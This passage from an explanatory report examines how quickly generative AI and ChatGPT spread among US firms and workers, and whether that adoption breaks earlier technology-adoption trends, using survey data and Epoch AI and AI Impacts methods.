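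The study also offers some evidence that people use generative AI more as they gain experience. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same economists, says that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. They suggest that learning to use it takes effort at first, and that people then apply it to other tasks. That would favor Evans's first explanation. But people with the most to gain from AI probably started earliest, so experience may not explain all the extra use.

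### Counting firms, workers and employment

Allen's note for the Federal Reserve shows how much the result also depends on whether a survey counts firms or people:

| What the survey counts | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | Census Bureau, December 2025 | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 41% |
| Labor force at firms that use large language models | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, November 2025 | 54% |
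| Labor force at firms that use any AI | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, November 2025 | 78% |

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Atlanta survey's 78% also covers robotics, autonomous vehicles and older kinds of machine learning, so 54% is the better figure to compare with the 41% of workers who use generative AI. The 54% should be higher than the 41%, because a firm counts as an adopter even if only some of its staff use the tool.

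Firm size explains much of the gap between 18% and 78%. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. If all of these large firms used AI and no smaller firm did, fewer than 1% of firms would have adopted AI, but more than half of all employees would work for a firm that had. Large firms have the highest adoption rates in both surveys.

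Firm size can't explain the whole gap, however. The Atlanta Fed's figure is still 69% when every firm in its sample is given equal weight. About 38% of those firms have fewer than 50 employees. Even if every larger firm used AI, about 20% of the small ones would also have to use it to reach 69%. Some of the larger firms surely don't use AI, so the small firms in the Atlanta survey must be using it considerably more than those in the Census Bureau's.

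Wording probably explains much of the remaining difference. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about "any of its business functions", which would include a shop owner who drafts emails with ChatGPT. Allen's growth figures imply a rate of just under 10% in September, so the published rate nearly doubled in three months, mostly because of the new question. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of seven technologies, which may remind them of uses they would otherwise forget. Allen says executives may also feel pressure to say they use AI, but doubts that employees' unapproved use of chatbots still explains much of the difference between surveys of firms and surveys of workers.

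All three headline figures can therefore be right, because they count different things.

Surveys that measure the same thing can still produce different results. A Federal Reserve household survey in October 2025 found that one worker in four used generative AI on the job, according to The Washington Times (2026). A month later, the Real-Time Population Survey found 41%, a difference too large for a month's growth to explain. Pew found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work in February 2026, which is much closer to the higher figure. Gallup's figure for the same month was 50%, but Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) notes that this includes anyone who uses AI at work at any point in a year. Only 28% used it daily or a few times a week.

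## Whether ChatGPT spread faster than earlier trends predict

Generative AI could have spread faster than the PC and the internet and still be on trend, because new technologies reached most households faster and faster over the 20th century. Calling it a discontinuity, or break with the past, requires an estimate of how fast a technology released in 2022 should have spread and a rule for how large a gap counts. Epoch AI has published such an estimate, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological change for clues about AI, has published such a rule. By that estimate and rule, generative AI is six to nine years ahead of the trend and qualifies as a discontinuity, but the trend is too rough for this to be a firm result.

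### What counts as a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the past trend the progress came. A jump equal to 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate counts as moderate, and one of 100 years or more counts as large.

Suppose a measure had been rising by two a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and has now jumped to 800. At the earlier rate, the increase of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in the energy explosives release for their weight. AlexNet, the program that made neural networks famous in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition.

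Ten years is not a very demanding threshold. AI Impacts found at least one jump of that size in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, although it had picked trends that seemed likely to contain one. It therefore also judges whether a discontinuity is "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that a new point off the trend line is unsurprising if the earlier data are sparse or scattered.

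ChatGPT's spread has to be compared with a trend across earlier technologies, based on how long each took to reach a given share of the population. ChatGPT's own user numbers can't provide that trend, because it had no users before its release.

### The trend in household technologies

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, published in July 2025, starts from a graph by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig of the share of US households that had electricity, a telephone, a microwave and other technologies, up to 2005. Epoch AI worked out how long each technology took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households, and fitted a line for each level. The line for 70% falls from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Epoch AI then extended the lines to 2022.

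| Share reached | Time the trend predicts | Time generative AI took | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 8 years | Just under 2 years (weekly ChatGPT use) | About 6 years |
| 30% | About 10½ years | About 2½ years (weekly ChatGPT use) | About 8 years |
| 50% | About 12 years | About 2½ years (any use of generative AI, ages 18–64) | About 9½ years |
| 70% | About 13 years | Not reached by mid-2026 | No data |

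The 50% row comes from a different source, the survey by Bick and colleagues, which counts any use of any generative AI tool among working-age adults. It found 48.0% in the first quarter of 2025 and 51.9% in the second. Generative AI seems to have reached 30% and 50% at about the same time only because the rows above use a narrower measure, weekly use of one chatbot among all Americans. By the survey's looser definition, generative AI had already passed 30% before August 2024.

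Epoch AI's date for 30% is probably too early. To estimate weekly users in the US, it multiplied OpenAI's worldwide count by the US share of visits to ChatGPT's website. But Pew found in early 2025 that only 34% of adults had ever used ChatGPT, so 30% of all Americans, children included, were probably not using it every week a few months later. A poll that Epoch AI published in December 2025 is better evidence. In it, about 35% of registered voters said they had used ChatGPT in the past week. Even if weekly use did not reach 30% until that month, three years after launch, the gap would still be about seven and a half years.

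AI Impacts' ten-year threshold applies to years of trend progress, meaning how much longer the old trend would have taken to produce a technology that spread this fast. The table instead shows how many years sooner after launch generative AI reached each level. Generative AI therefore doesn't fail the test just because every gap in the table is under ten years.

Those numbers are much larger because adoption times fell slowly. The time to reach 70% fell by about 23 years over the 20th century, or 0.23 years per year, and Epoch AI says the times for lower levels fell more slowly. Even at 0.23 years per year, it would take another 41 years for the predicted time to reach 50% to fall from 12 years to two and a half. The trend would therefore not have predicted adoption this fast until about 2063, which makes generative AI a moderate discontinuity.

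This straight-line trend can't continue forever, because by about 2074 technologies would reach 70% of households instantly. If adoption times instead shrink by a constant percentage, the fall from 40 years to 17 is a little under 0.9% a year. At that rate, getting from 12 years to two and a half would take more than 180 years, so generative AI would be a large discontinuity. AI Impacts leaves the choice of curve to the researcher's judgment, but leans towards the constant percentage in doubtful cases.

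### What the sample leaves out

Epoch AI kept only technologies that had reached all four levels by 2005, which left a very small sample of successes. Including products that never caught on would have made past adoption look slower and ChatGPT more exceptional.

The cutoff also makes adoption times seem to fall faster than they really did, because it excludes slow recent technologies. A technology from 1985 could enter the sample only if it reached 70% within 20 years, whereas one from 1900 had more than a century. (The figure of 17 years for 2000 is an extrapolation, since a product introduced that year had only five years of data.) The exaggerated decline also makes Epoch AI's predicted adoption time for 2022 too short, and so understates how far ahead generative AI is.

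Comparing household adoption of the telephone with individual use of ChatGPT has a similar effect, because one telephone was enough to count a whole family as adopters.

The 10% level is an exception because its trend line slopes slightly upward in Epoch AI's sample and is flat when all the technologies in the graph are included. The early stage of adoption had not been getting faster, so extending the trend by any number of years would not have lowered the prediction from eight years to two. ChatGPT was still six years faster than predicted, but that gap cannot be converted into years of progress along the trend.

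The internet is the most important omission, and leaving it out has the opposite effect. Epoch AI dropped it because it had not reached 70% of households by 2005. Yet about half of Americans were using it by 2001, six years after the 1995 starting date that Bick and colleagues chose, while the trend predicts about 12 years even for a technology from 2022. The internet was therefore already spreading much faster than the older technologies had. Computers stayed close to the trend, taking 22 years from the release of the IBM PC to reach 70% of working-age adults, compared with about 21 years on Epoch AI's line for a technology from 1981.

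It is therefore debatable whether generative AI broke the old trend or continued a faster one that began with the internet. AI Impacts' convention is to assume that progress has permanently sped up only after two jumps in a row. By that convention, the old trend is still the right standard for ChatGPT, but it would not be for the next technology.

### Moving the starting dates

Every figure so far also depends on the start date chosen for each technology. OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier large language model, in 2020. The Apple II, Commodore PET and TRS-80 home computers went on sale in 1977, four years before the IBM PC. Mosaic, the browser that made the World Wide Web popular, appeared in 1993.

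| Level reached | From the usual starting date | From an earlier starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, 60% of people aged 18–64 | About 3½ years (ChatGPT, 2022) | About 6 years (GPT-3, 2020) |
| Internet, 60% of people aged 18–64 | A little over 6 years (commercial traffic, 1995) | About 8 years (Mosaic, 1993) |
| Computers, half of adults | About 16 years (IBM PC, 1981) | About 20 years (first home computers, 1977) |

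Counting from GPT-3 would cut the gaps with Epoch AI's trend to about four, six and seven years, but generative AI would still be ahead at every level. At 50%, the gap would equal about 30 years of progress on the straight-line trend, still above AI Impacts' threshold.

The comparison with the internet depends more on the start dates chosen. If both technologies are counted from their early versions, generative AI took about six years and the internet about eight, which leaves generative AI with a smaller lead. The lead disappears almost entirely if generative AI starts in 2020 and the internet in 1995, but those dates mark different stages, because GPT-3 was a tool for software developers and 1995 was when the internet opened to ordinary commerce.

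Language models are decades old, but Epoch AI rejects counting from their invention because models from before about 2020 were much less useful. That seems right for a study of adoption, since people could hardly adopt the technology before it could do what they now use it for. The same reasoning counts somewhat against starting in 2020, because GPT-3 was never a product for the general public.

### Comparing ChatGPT with free apps

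ChatGPT has more in common with a free app than with a refrigerator. Among apps, it looks much less exceptional.

In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, written for AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) collected user numbers for several popular services and divided them by the number of people online at the time. Newer apps spread faster even after this adjustment, so the growth of the internet doesn't fully explain their speed. ChatGPT was an outlier, but Pokémon Go had spread faster in 2016. Korzekwa notes that Pokémon Go had months of publicity before its release, while ChatGPT had none.

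Korzekwa's figures also allow a rough comparison with the earlier trend. Facebook, launched in 2004, took 1,608 days to reach 100 million users, and Instagram, launched in 2010, took 854. If that time had kept shrinking at the same percentage rate, an app released in late 2022 would have needed about nine months. ChatGPT took between two and eleven months, with the low end depending on whether the UBS estimate is right, so it may have been well ahead of this trend or slightly behind it.

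Two points make a very weak trend, and Twitter, which launched between them, took longer than either. The test still shows that the answer depends heavily on which technologies are used for comparison. Generative AI clearly spread faster than household technologies, whatever starting date one picks. The comparison with free apps relies on one bank's estimate, and Pokémon Go had spread faster six years earlier.

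Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor object to the usual app comparisons for another reason. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter are of little use until a user's friends have joined, that Spotify was invitation-only at first, and that Netflix required a subscription. All of these would grow more slowly than a free tool that is useful on the first day. Narayanan and Kapoor are more impressed that Instagram reached a million users in two and a half months in 2010, when it ran only on iPhones.

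### Why it spread so fast

Evans calls the comparison with PCs, the web and smartphones "skewed" because ChatGPT is "just a website". Nobody had to buy a thousand-dollar device or wait for a phone company to lay broadband cables. Bick and colleagues also note that early PC users had to buy expensive hardware and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription. They add that ChatGPT takes no technical skill to use.

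This explanation fits the original survey results, in which nearly all of generative AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work, where people had to buy their own computers. Bick and colleagues also conclude that if people adopt a free tool about as readily as earlier users adopted an expensive one, they may value the free tool less.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that instant access probably made AI spread only slightly faster. In their view, companies can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but people still need time to learn how to use it, and organizations need even longer to change. Their conclusion may be true of the deep changes in working habits they have in mind, but it is harder to reconcile with the number of people who use generative AI at all, which is what the trend test measures.

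Low cost can't be the whole explanation, because many free websites never attract many users. Google's chatbot Bard was also free, and came from a much better-known company. Yet Fortune reported that in mid-2023 Bard was outside Similarweb's top three chatbot sites and ranked behind Character.ai, a start-up's service for designing one's own chatbots. Bard came out months after ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's earlier release may have mattered as much as its low cost.

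There was no sudden leap in the underlying technology, which would have been the obvious alternative explanation. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a fine-tuned version of a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training early that year. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. OpenAI had used nearly the same methods for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions.

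In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of the earlier models. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year.

Two days before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, a model for developers that was also from the GPT-3.5 series. VentureBeat (2022) described it as better at complex instructions and longer texts, but only ChatGPT, which anyone could try for free, became famous.

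The number of users therefore jumped without a comparable jump in ability, at least as benchmarks measure it. Benchmarks probably missed part of the improvement. Schulman said ChatGPT was better at working out what people wanted, and that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it. That could make an otherwise useless tool useful to someone who doesn't write software. Nobody has separated the effects of the price, the chat format and the publicity. Even Leike, one of ChatGPT's makers, said "We don't know" about what was driving its popularity.

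### The initial burst and the growth that followed

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ChatGPT's first two months are weak evidence of lasting adoption, because they mostly show how many people will try something that everyone is talking about. Usage did later stall. Web traffic fell in June 2023, and TheWrap's *ChatGPT’s Growth Is Flatlining* later reported declines in five of the previous eight months, leaving traffic 11% below its May 2023 peak. People switching from the website to the new phone app can't explain much of the decline, since the app had fewer users in total than Snapchat had gained in a single quarter.

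Growth then picked up again. If UBS was right, ChatGPT gained about 50 million monthly users a month in its first two months. Between November 2023 and August 2024, it added only about 11 million weekly users a month. In the first half of 2025, it added roughly 50 million weekly users a month, according to Epoch AI. The difference between counting monthly and weekly users can't explain a slowdown and recovery this large.

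The comparison with household technologies depends mostly on this later growth. If Americans made up about 16% of ChatGPT's users in January 2023, as Epoch AI estimates for March 2025, then about 16 million of UBS's 100 million users were American, or 5% of the US population. Weekly use did not reach 10% until almost two years after launch, by which time most people who were only curious had had plenty of time to stop using it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore applies to the two-month record but not to Epoch AI's result. According to *How People Use ChatGPT*, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, less than three years after its release, even though the world's population is much poorer than that of the US.

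In the US, growth may be slowing. The share of people who used AI tools at least once or twice a week was 36.5% in the early summer of 2025 and 38.9% in November, which Epoch AI calls essentially flat. But the share in the survey by Bick and colleagues, which also counts occasional users, kept rising into 2026. On Epoch AI's trend, a technology released in 2022 would reach 70% adoption in late 2035. Generative AI was at 61.8% of working-age adults in the second quarter of 2026, so it would have to gain only about one percentage point a year to match the trend.
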